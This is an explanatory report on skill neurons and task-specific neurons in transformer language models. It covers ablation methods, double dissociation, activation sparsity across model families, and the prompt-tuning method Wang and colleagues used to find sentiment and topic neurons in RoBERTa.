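# Skill neurons and functional specialization in pretrained transformers

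## Neurons, skills and what specialization means

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass these through a stack of layers with the same design. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody assigns a purpose to any of them. Even so, some of the network's small computing units, called neurons, respond much more to one kind of task than to others, or matter much more for it. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found such neurons in RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. They used prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. One neuron's output on those vectors tended to be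 much higher for sentences with a positive tone than for negative ones.

They called these units skill neurons. A skill here is the ability to do a kind of task, such as judging sentiment or adding numbers, measured by performance on a test set. Other researchers have since used other methods to look for similar units. "Task-specific neuron" is the general term for a neuron that any method ranks high for one task and low for others.

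In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that a single unit in a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, tracked the sentiment of product reviews. In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", units tied to particular facts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* as background to their search for neurons that specialize in whole domains, such as language or social reasoning.

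### What a neuron is

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to that vector twice: an attention sublayer adds information from other tokens' vectors, then a feed-forward sublayer adds something computed from the token's own vector alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token it could predict. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains the residual stream and the rest of the architecture.

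The neurons sit in the feed-forward sublayer, which holds about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constant terms, the sublayer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the sublayer, and i numbers the neurons. The vector kᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i. Its dot product with x is a single number, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The function f is a simple nonlinear function; a common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result, f(kᵢ · x), is the neuron's activation for that token. The vector vᵢ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. The sublayer multiplies vᵢ by the activation and adds the product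 to the residual stream. A neuron is therefore the pair kᵢ and vᵢ, and switching it off deletes one term from the sum. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition of a neuron.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 1,024-entry vectors and 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 neurons in all. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four neurons per vector entry as the usual ratio. They sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the top layer was most active on text about television shows. But a single neuron usually doesn't determine a layer's output, because the contributions of all the layer's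 neurons are added together. In at least about 68% of examples, the word that the layer's total output ranked highest was different from the word that any single neuron's vᵢ ranked highest.

Wang and colleagues point out that some papers use "neuron" for what this report calls the activation, and others use it for one entry of a token's vector. Counts of "neurons" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

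Most current models use a slightly more complicated unit. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a gated version named SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted it. Each neuron gets a third vector, the gate gᵢ:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ · x) (kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Swish behaves much like ReLU, except that it is smooth and dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The activation is now a product of two numbers, one from the gate and one from kᵢ. If gᵢ · x is 3 and kᵢ · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of vᵢ from the residual stream. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation is never negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also point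 out that reversing the signs of both kᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation on happy sentences is therefore an accident of training, and a search for only high positive activations will miss part of what the neuron contributes.

### Four claims

"This neuron is specialized for sentiment" can mean at least four things, and each takes a different experiment to establish.

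*Selectivity* is the claim that a neuron's activation predicts the task's label. To test it, a researcher records the activation on labelled examples and checks how well a threshold sorts them. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require intervening on the model, but it shows only a correlation. Later layers may not use the neuron's output, so a neuron could sort reviews perfectly without contributing to the model's classification of them.

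*Necessity* is the claim that the model performs worse on the task without the neuron. Researchers test this by disabling the neuron, or more often a set of neurons, and measuring the drop in accuracy. Since any damage may lower accuracy, the test needs a control, usually an equal number of neurons picked at random. A null result is also hard to interpret, because if twenty neurons carry the same information, the model can lose any one of them without losing accuracy. Most experiments therefore remove dozens or thousands of neurons at once.

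*Specificity* is the claim that removing a set of neurons does not reduce performance on other tasks. Any performance lost on those tasks is collateral damage. The strength of the claim depends on which other tasks the researcher tested. For example, removing the neurons might leave arithmetic intact but halve the model's performance in French, and a study that didn't test French would miss the loss.

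*Consistency* is the claim that the same holds in other models. The weak form is only that every model has some small set of neurons with the property in question, because neuron numbers don't match across models (neuron 1,935 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 1,935 in another). The strong form is that individual neurons can be paired across models.

Units that are selective for a task are not always specific to it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. In networks with one kind of activation function, 74% of the units looked specialized for one of the two tasks, and disabling them produced a clear separation, 0.59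 on the paper's index. In networks with another activation function, 30% of units still looked specialized, but disabling them did so much collateral damage that the index was 0.00. These networks are not transformers, but the same lesson applies to transformers.

### Ways of switching a neuron off

Researchers call the removal of a neuron's contribution ablation. Four versions are common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
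- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs.
- Noise ablation adds a random number to it.
- Counterfactual ablation, also known as resampling, replaces it with the activation that the same neuron had on a different input, often one that is nearly identical but has a different correct answer.

The choice of replacement value affects the result. Rai and colleagues explain that zeros and random noise are arbitrary values that may never have occurred in training, so accuracy can fall simply because the later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. An average is safer but can be just as unnatural. If activations always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which never occurs. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by using a value from a real input. Han and colleagues, for example, pair the problem 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 and transfer activations from one to the other.

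Counterfactual ablation can also miss neurons that the model needs. A neuron that is equally active on both sums keeps its value after the swap, so it appears irrelevant even if the model could not add without it. Low collateral damage is therefore weaker evidence under counterfactual ablation than under zero ablation. Han and colleagues rightly repeated their experiments with zeros and averages, and got similar results.

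### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the problem of specificity long before anyone could disable an artificial neuron. Their standard of evidence is the double dissociation, which Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955. In a double dissociation, damage to one brain site impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second site does the reverse. Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard for showing that a system has separable parts, and treat selectivity as a proxy for it.

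Take an imaginary model that scores 92% on sentiment and 90% on addition when intact. A double dissociation would look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment neurons off | 58% | 89% |
| Addition neurons off | 91% | 31% |

Either row of the table by itself would show only a single dissociation, which Teuber thought too weak because one task may just be more fragile than the other. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts the example Teuber had in mind, Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while losses of up to 50% did not affect its ability to run a simpler one. A researcher who tested only a 30% lesion might have concluded that the rat had a separate centre for complex mazes. It is easy to make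 the same mistake about a language model when damage impairs addition but spares sentiment. The top row rules out the possibility that addition is just more fragile, because there addition survives damage that ruins sentiment.

The two rows together are much stronger evidence than one alone. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives the formal reason, in the context of experiments on visual awareness. If one measure goes up while another goes down, the two cannot both rise and fall with a single underlying quantity. If both accuracies depended only on the general health of the model, the sentiment column would imply that the model is healthier with its addition neurons off than with its sentiment neurons off, and the addition column would imply the opposite. General health alone therefore cannot explain both accuracies.

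The argument works only if we compare scores within each column. Suppose the top row read 60% and 80%, and the bottom row 55% and 30%. Each ablation still seems to impair a different task, since sentiment is the worse task in the top row and addition in the bottom one. Yet the second ablation leaves the model worse at both tasks, so it may simply do more damage overall, with addition deteriorating faster than sentiment as the damage grows. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes this as a resource artefact and distinguishes it from the strong, crossed-over kind of double dissociation. Two patients with reading disorders illustrate the strong kind. KT could read every made-up word but only 47% of words with irregular spelling. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones.

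Even a strong double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate components. Davies argues that it supports separate components as the best available explanation, just as evidence supports any scientific theory, and that other explanations can compete. Bullinaria offers one from simulated networks with no separate parts. Damage spread over the whole network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency protects the former and regularity protects the latter.

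Language models are in some ways better subjects than patients, because a researcher can disable chosen neurons exactly, restore them, and try again on an identical copy. But the researcher, unlike a neurologist studying injuries, has usually searched through many thousands of neurons for those that seem to matter for one task and little for another. Some of the separation between tasks will then be due to chance, so the accuracies in the table mean little unless they were measured on examples that weren't used in the search. Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture. The corresponding assumption for language models is the consistency claim, which researchers have to test.

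Specificity can fail because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Disabling such a neuron affects all of them. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Geva and colleagues' students identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, though some of those may have been related, and researchers still dispute how much neurons mix unrelated concepts.

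### Removing a skill

Much of the practical interest in these questions comes from the prospect of removing skills from a trained model. A developer may find that a model gives competent help with making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Training it to refuse such requests leaves the skill in the weights, where a clever prompt or further training may bring it out again. If the skill depended on a small set of neurons, the developer could delete them and release the rest of the model.

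Selectivity would only help the developer find candidate neurons. If those neurons are not necessary for the skill, the model keeps it after the developer deletes them. If they are not specific to the skill, deleting them also removes ordinary biology or programming ability. If they are not consistent across models, the developer must repeat the search for every new model, a problem that Rai and colleagues foresee for interpretability research in general.

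A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill would not need a double dissociation. The top row of the table would be enough, with the dangerous skill in the first column and everything worth keeping in the second, because the developer does not need another deletion that removes the harmless skills. But the skills would be much harder to separate. Sentiment and addition are fairly easy to separate because they have little in common, whereas dangerous skills are closely related to useful ones. For example, explaining how a virus spreads draws on much of the same knowledge as making one spread faster, and an ablation would have to remove the dangerous ability while leaving the useful one intact.

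## Activation sparsity and how few neurons a token needs

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a model's neurons is active, or matters, for any one token. How specialized the neurons can be depends partly on this sparsity. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so deleting it makes no difference to that token. If the neurons that matter for sentiment all stay at zero while a model adds numbers, deleting them can't affect addition. But deleting any group would change the computation for every task if every neuron were strongly active on every token, and no group could then belong to one task alone.

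### Lazy neurons

Sparsity is easiest to measure in models that use ReLU, because their inactive neurons output exactly zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted the nonzero activations in T5-Base, a text model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about half of the activations were nonzero, as expected from random weights. By the end of training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. In a vision transformer, which classifies images, 6.3% of activations were nonzero after training.

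Different tokens use different neurons, but these averages alone can't show that, because they would look the same if a few neurons were always active and the rest never were. Li and colleagues therefore followed each neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons were active on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active on fewer than one token in ten, and none was inactive throughout.

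Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions was that sparse. Making the layers wider lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised the number of active neurons.

Sparsity does not require meaningful data. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They then combined random pixels with random labels and never showed the model the same image twice, so that it could not memorize the answers. Some middle layers became denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, so the data do affect how sparse a network becomes, but this is still far below the 50% of an untrained network. A network trained on random labels has no skill to specialize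 in beyond memorizing its training set, so sparsity alone is not evidence of functional specialization.

Li and colleagues tentatively attribute sparsity to the way training begins. Suppose that the sublayer's output is the model's final answer, y is the correct answer, and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. If the error is ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖², its derivative with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

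At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random numbers centred on zero, unrelated to one another and to y. Averaging over such weights removes every term of the derivative except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive whenever the neuron is active. Training therefore lowers the error by pushing active neurons towards zero, which reduces the noise that these untrained neurons contribute. The same result has been proved for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The proof covers only the first moments of training, because afterwards the weights depend on the correct answers. In T5, however, the share of active neurons continued to fall for some time before it levelled off.

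### Differences between layers

Two layers can be equally sparse on each token but differ in how widely tokens share neurons. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons were active on a single token and how many were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

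| Layer | Active on an average token | Active at least once in the batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the share of tokens on which an average neuron is active, excluding neurons that the batch never activated. This share is about 31% in the first layer and 3% in the last. A neuron active on almost a third of all tokens is unlikely to be specific to one task, so in this model the last layer could contain far more task-specific neurons than the first.

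Other models have different patterns. In T5 and the vision transformers, Li and colleagues found that the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) found that the first two layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were the least active and that activity peaked elsewhere in the first half of the network. A researcher looking for task-specific neurons can't assume they will be at the same depth in every model.

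### Measuring sparsity without zeros

Counting zeros is not a useful measure of sparsity in most current models, because the Swish function in their gates, also known as SiLU, almost never outputs an exact zero. One exception is Nemotron-H-8B, which uses the square of ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of its activations are zero on average.

The choice of activation function can greatly change a model's sparsity with little effect on its performance. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) compared versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ReLU, SiLU and GELU. They performed similarly, but the ReLU version was much sparser. According to *Sparsing Law* (2024), more training data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) cites evidence that replacing a trained model's activation function with ReLU and then fine-tuning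 it produces much less sparsity in gated layers than in ungated ones.

Researchers therefore ask how many neurons matter, rather than how many have nonzero activations. In the top-k method, they rank a layer's neurons for each token by the absolute value of their activations, keep the top k, and set the rest to zero. They then measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

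This works because a neuron with a small activation usually adds little to the sublayer's output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, found that the activations in a layer of Qwen3-8B were sharply concentrated around zero. In most of the models they tested, keeping only the strongest 30% of activations raised perplexity by less than 3%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for a model with a loss of 2.00, a 3% rise in perplexity corresponds to a 1.5% rise in loss, to 2.03.

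The ranking is imperfect because it ignores the outgoing weights. A neuron with a modest activation and a long vector vᵢ may contribute more than one with a strong activation and a short vector, but the method would discard it first. The method therefore gives an upper estimate of how many neurons a token needs.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured accuracy instead of loss. They kept the most strongly activated neurons until these made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total activation, which gave results close to top-k. They then measured the largest share of neurons a model could do without while keeping 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tests. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share rose from 50.2% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 74.1% in the 27-billion one. The trend was less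 regular in other model families. In Qwen2.5, for example, the share was 71.2% in the 3-billion model but only 65.7% in the 32-billion one.

The share of activations that could be removed also depended on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 83% of activations on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 51% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Some of the gap may be noise, since 1% of accuracy is only a few questions on a small test. Even a real gap would show only that one task needs more neurons than the other, not that the two tasks use different neurons.

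### Smaller shares, larger numbers

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a much lower figure in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Each of the model's feed-forward layers is divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.00, a rise of that size lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Goodfire uses the result to argue that researchers can study neurons one at a time.

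The 7.8% figure excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the experiment left intact. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in the LessWrong forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. If all active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough for the same loss. Neither percentage counts the neurons in experts that the router did not choose.

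The post mainly compares 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning they compute every neuron for every token, and six are mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, larger models required a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The latter is not far from the 25.9% that the 27-billion-parameter model required to keep its accuracy in experiments by Szatkowski and colleagues.

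The number of neurons, however, rose in every family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token, all layers | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two trends are compatible because the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so even with a little over half the share, it needs about twenty times as many for each token. That is nearly eight times as many as the smallest model has in total. The permitted 2.9% rise in loss is slightly stricter for larger models because their loss is lower to begin with, but this probably explains little of such a large difference. Size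 is not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needs fewer neurons than the 2-billion-parameter Granite model.

Even with sparse activation, a quarter of a million neurons take part in predicting a single word. For anyone hoping to understand or edit a model neuron by neuron, that number matters more than the share of neurons that are active.

The number also depends on how the model is trained. Cetin and colleagues trained gated models with ReLU and added a mild penalty on the size of activations. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the average number of neurons active on each token from 911 of the 5,632 in a layer to under 30, and the model did essentially as well on seven reasoning tests. Across models trained with the penalty, the average per layer fell from 39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 2 billion. The 23 models showed the opposite trend, although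 the comparison is loose because one count is per layer and the other covers the whole model. Ordinary training probably does little to limit how many neurons a model uses, so the model uses more than it needs.

The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the busiest token in a layer often had more than ten times the average number. Fragments of web addresses and beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons. The first few tokens of any text activated the most, along with informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". A test full of chemical names may therefore activate many neurons that a test full of stock phrases does not, simply because its words are harder to predict.

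### From sparse tokens to specialized neurons

Sparsity makes tasks look separate even when they aren't. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and a researcher lists the 1,000 that seem to matter most for sentiment and the 1,000 that seem to matter most for addition. If both lists were random, each sentiment neuron would have a 10% chance of being on the addition list, so the lists would share about 100 neurons, with a standard deviation of 9. About 90% of the sentiment neurons would be missing from the addition list by chance alone. An overlap this small therefore isn't evidence that the tasks use different neurons.

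In general, if each list contains a share s of N neurons, two random lists have about N × s² neurons in common. For the same layer of 10,000, this gives:

| Share of neurons on each list | Neurons on each list | Shared by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (untrained ReLU network) | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 21.5% (largest Gemma 3 model) | 2,150 | 462 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2.7% (T5-Base) | 270 | 7 |

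The labels in the first column only show where each share comes from, since the list for a whole task can be longer than the list for one token. A list of every neuron that was active at least once during a task would be nearly useless. If each token activated a random 3% of neurons, 100 tokens would activate 95% of them. The list has to be based on how often, or how strongly, each neuron is active across the whole task.

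In practice, lists will often overlap by more than the formula predicts, because some neurons are active on a large share of all text. Suppose 500 such neurons appear on every list of 1,000, and the other 500 places are filled at random from the remaining 9,500 neurons. Two lists would then share about 526 neurons, even if the tasks were unrelated. That overlap would look like strong evidence of a common mechanism against a baseline of 100, but it is the overlap expected by chance once the baseline accounts for these generally active neurons.

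A model that uses few neurons on each token may still need most of its neurons across many tokens. The top-k method chooses a new set for every token, so a neuron it discards for one token may be essential for a later one. Early in training, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that had been inactive throughout a batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero from then on. The model became as accurate as one with all its neurons. When they did the same to a random 30%, performance collapsed, even though more than 90% of the neurons in every layer end up inactive on an average token.

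Even when two tasks reliably use different neurons, the cause may be vocabulary instead of skill. Film reviews contain words like "boring", and sums contain digits. A model whose neurons responded only to the current word would therefore use different neurons for the two tasks without having any neuron for judging sentiment or adding. To tell which is the cause, a researcher has to hold the token fixed and change what the model must do with it.

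## Finding skill neurons with prompt tuning

One way to hold the token fixed is to add the same artificial tokens to every input and record the neurons' activations only on those. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 using prompt tuning, which other researchers had developed to adapt large models to new tasks by training only a small number of parameters.

### Soft prompts

An ordinary prompt is text, and the model first converts each of its tokens into a vector. Prompt tuning skips the text and trains the vectors directly. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) proposes a version in which the model's own weights stay frozen. For each labelled example, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each prompt vector would affect the probability of the correct answer, then shifts the vectors to make that answer more likely.

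The result is called a soft prompt. It doesn't have to resemble any real words, and Lester and colleagues found theirs hard to interpret. A five-token prompt for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model contains only 20,480 numbers. Prompt tuning worked as well as training all the weights in models of that size, but it did worse in smaller models.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, RoBERTa-base. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), it has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. RoBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, so they gave it a blank, then 127 prompt vectors, then the sentence to classify. They trained the prompt to make the model fill the blank with "Positive" or "Negative". The prompt has 97,536 trainable numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's size.

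The prompt vectors enter the first layer with the same values whatever the sentence is. If a neuron's activation on a prompt token differs between two sentences, the difference must come from the sentences, through the attention sublayers. Using prompt tokens also avoids having to combine a neuron's separate activations on each token of the sentence. Earlier researchers combined them by taking an average or a maximum, but when Wang and colleagues tried both, they found hardly any neurons that predicted the label well.

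Fixing the token doesn't fully solve the problem of vocabulary, however. Attention can carry information about the presence of the word "boring" to the prompt token just as easily as it can carry information about whether the review is positive or negative.

### Scoring a neuron

Take a task with two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of neuron N on prompt token p when the input sentence is x. The first step is to average this over all the sentences in the training set, which gives the neuron's baseline activation:

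a_base(N, p) = (1/|D_train|) Σ a(N, p, x)

On a separate validation set, the neuron's prediction is 1 if its activation is above the baseline and 0 otherwise. Acc(N, p) is the share of validation sentences for which this prediction is correct.

A neuron that is reliably low on positive sentences is just as informative as one that is reliably high. The neuron's predictivity on the token is therefore

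Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Here is an invented example with eight validation sentences and a baseline of 0.20.

| Sentence | Label | Activation | Prediction | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A joy from start to finish | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | no |
| Sharp, funny and moving | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | no |
| The cast is superb | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | yes |
| I would watch it again | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | no |
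| Dull and far too long | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | no |
| The plot makes no sense | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | no |
| A waste of two hours | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | no |
| Nobody seems to care | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | yes |

Two of the eight predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 0.25. The predictivity is 0.75 because reversing every prediction would make six of them correct.

The neuron has a score like this on each of the 127 prompt tokens, and the method keeps only the best. Suppose that is 0.875, from a token on which seven sentences came out right. Wang and colleagues trained five prompts, each with a different random starting point and order of the data, and averaged the neuron's best scores:

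Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ max over p in Pₖ of Pred(N, p)

Here Pₖ is the k-th prompt. If the five best scores were 0.875, 0.75, 0.875, 1.00 and 0.75, the neuron's overall predictivity would be 0.85. The last step is to rank all 36,864 neurons by this number. The skill neurons are the ones at the top, and the researcher chooses how many to count. All five prompts use the same copy of RoBERTa, so we can't tell from the average whether a separately trained copy would have similar neurons.

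A single threshold can't sort sentences into three groups, so tasks with three labels need an extra step. In MNLI, for example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wang and colleagues split this task into two-way questions, one separating entailment from contradiction and the other separating neutral from the rest. They ranked the neurons separately for each question, still using prompts trained on the full task, and took equal numbers from the two rankings, so the top 100 skill neurons for MNLI include 50 from each.

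### One neuron against the whole model

The table compares the best neurons' accuracy with the full model's after prompt tuning. For the two tasks with three labels, Wang and colleagues took the best neuron for each question and trained a logistic regression classifier on the two neurons' activations.

| Task | What the model must decide | Best neuron or pair | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
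| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| IMDB | The same, for reviews from the film website | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| QNLI | Does a passage contain the answer to a question? | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| AG News | Is an article about business or sport? | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| DBpedia | Is an article about a company or an athlete? | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 74.7% | 76.8% |
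| TweetEval | Is a tweet positive, negative or neutral? | 56.0% | 70.0% |

On all five tasks with two labels, a single neuron scores within half a point of the whole model. Two of these tasks are very easy because Wang and colleagues kept only two topics from each of the news and encyclopedia datasets.

TweetEval is the exception. The pair of neurons scores 56.0% on it, less than 8 points better than a program that always answers "neutral". The tweets come from a competition that Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2017) describe in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, and 5,937 of the 12,284 test tweets are neutral, so that program would score 48.3%. The tuned model beats it by almost 22 points.

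One neuron can do as well as a model with 36,864 of them because its input, the residual stream, already includes contributions from all the earlier layers. If those layers have encoded that a review is positive, the activation of any neuron whose incoming weights point in the right direction will reflect it.

In the last layer, such a neuron may not affect the answer. RoBERTa's answer comes from the vector at the blank, and no attention follows the last feed-forward sublayer to move information between positions, so a last-layer neuron's output at a prompt token can't affect the answer. The neuron may do something useful at the blank, but predictivity doesn't measure that.

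### Luck and untrained models

With so many neurons to choose from, some will score well by chance. Suppose that every neuron's predictions on 1,000 sentences are random, each with an even chance of being correct. The number of correct predictions then averages 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 16. The highest of 36,864 such scores will typically be a little more than four standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring neuron would get about 57% right.

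The real validation set for SST-2 has 13,470 sentences, so luck affects the scores much less than in the eight-sentence example above. If neurons made random predictions, the luckiest would score about 52%, even when scored on the best of 127 independent tokens. Real neurons and tokens are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances and lowers the figure further. Luck therefore can't explain a score of 91.6%. It could with only eight sentences, where a neuron with random predictions would have a 63% chance of perfect predictivity on at least one of 127 independent tokens.

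An untrained network is a stricter baseline than random guessing, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. Wang and colleagues searched for skill neurons in RoBERTa models with random weights and random prompts, and then in the pretrained model with random prompts. The last column repeats the results for tuned prompts.

| Task | Untrained model, random prompt | Pretrained model, random prompt | Pretrained model, tuned prompt |
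| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 78.1% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 58.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% |
| QNLI | 54.3% | 69.5% | 86.0% |
| AG News | 62.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| DBpedia | 60.9% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| MNLI | 32.2% | 39.8% | 74.7% |
| TweetEval | 48.3% | 48.2% | 56.0% |

On SST-2, the untrained model performs at about chance. It does clearly better on the two topic tasks, probably because articles about sport and business use such different words that even random mixtures of their word vectors differ. But its best neurons still do far worse than the pretrained model's.

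Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pretraining and that prompt tuning only makes them visible. In one sense this has to be true, since prompt tuning doesn't change the neurons' weights. But how selective the neurons are without a tuned prompt depends on the task. For topics, almost all of the selectivity is already there. For the film reviews in SST-2, pretraining accounts for about 25 of the 39 points between the untrained model and the tuned prompt, while for MNLI it accounts for only 8 of 43. On TweetEval, the pretrained model with a random prompt does no better than always answering "neutral". Prompts written by hand gave similar results, with 40.5% on MNLI and 48.6% on TweetEval. On these two tasks, the tuned prompt seems to supply much of what makes the neurons selective.

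### What the neurons respond to

All seven tasks used the same answer words, "Positive" and "Negative", with "Neutral" added for tasks with three labels. A neuron that only prepared the model to output "Positive" could therefore look like a skill neuron for every task. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer words with random words from RoBERTa's vocabulary, trained new prompts, and ranked the neurons again. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average across five random choices of words was 0.87, so the rankings depend little on which word the model has to produce. However, the few neurons at the top could change places without much effect on a correlation calculated over thousands of neurons.

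Similar tasks also have similar neuron rankings. The rankings for the three sentiment tasks were closer to one another than to those for the topic tasks or for MNLI and QNLI, and the separation was clearer in the higher layers. This is evidence that a neuron's usefulness depends on the kind of task, since a neuron that was useful for any classification would rank high on every task.

A soft prompt trained for one task sometimes works on another, and earlier research found that it tends to work better when the two tasks' prompts activate many of the same neurons. The correlation between this overlap and how well the prompt transfers was 0.53 across all neurons, and it rose to 0.71 when Wang and colleagues counted only the top 20% of skill neurons for the new task.

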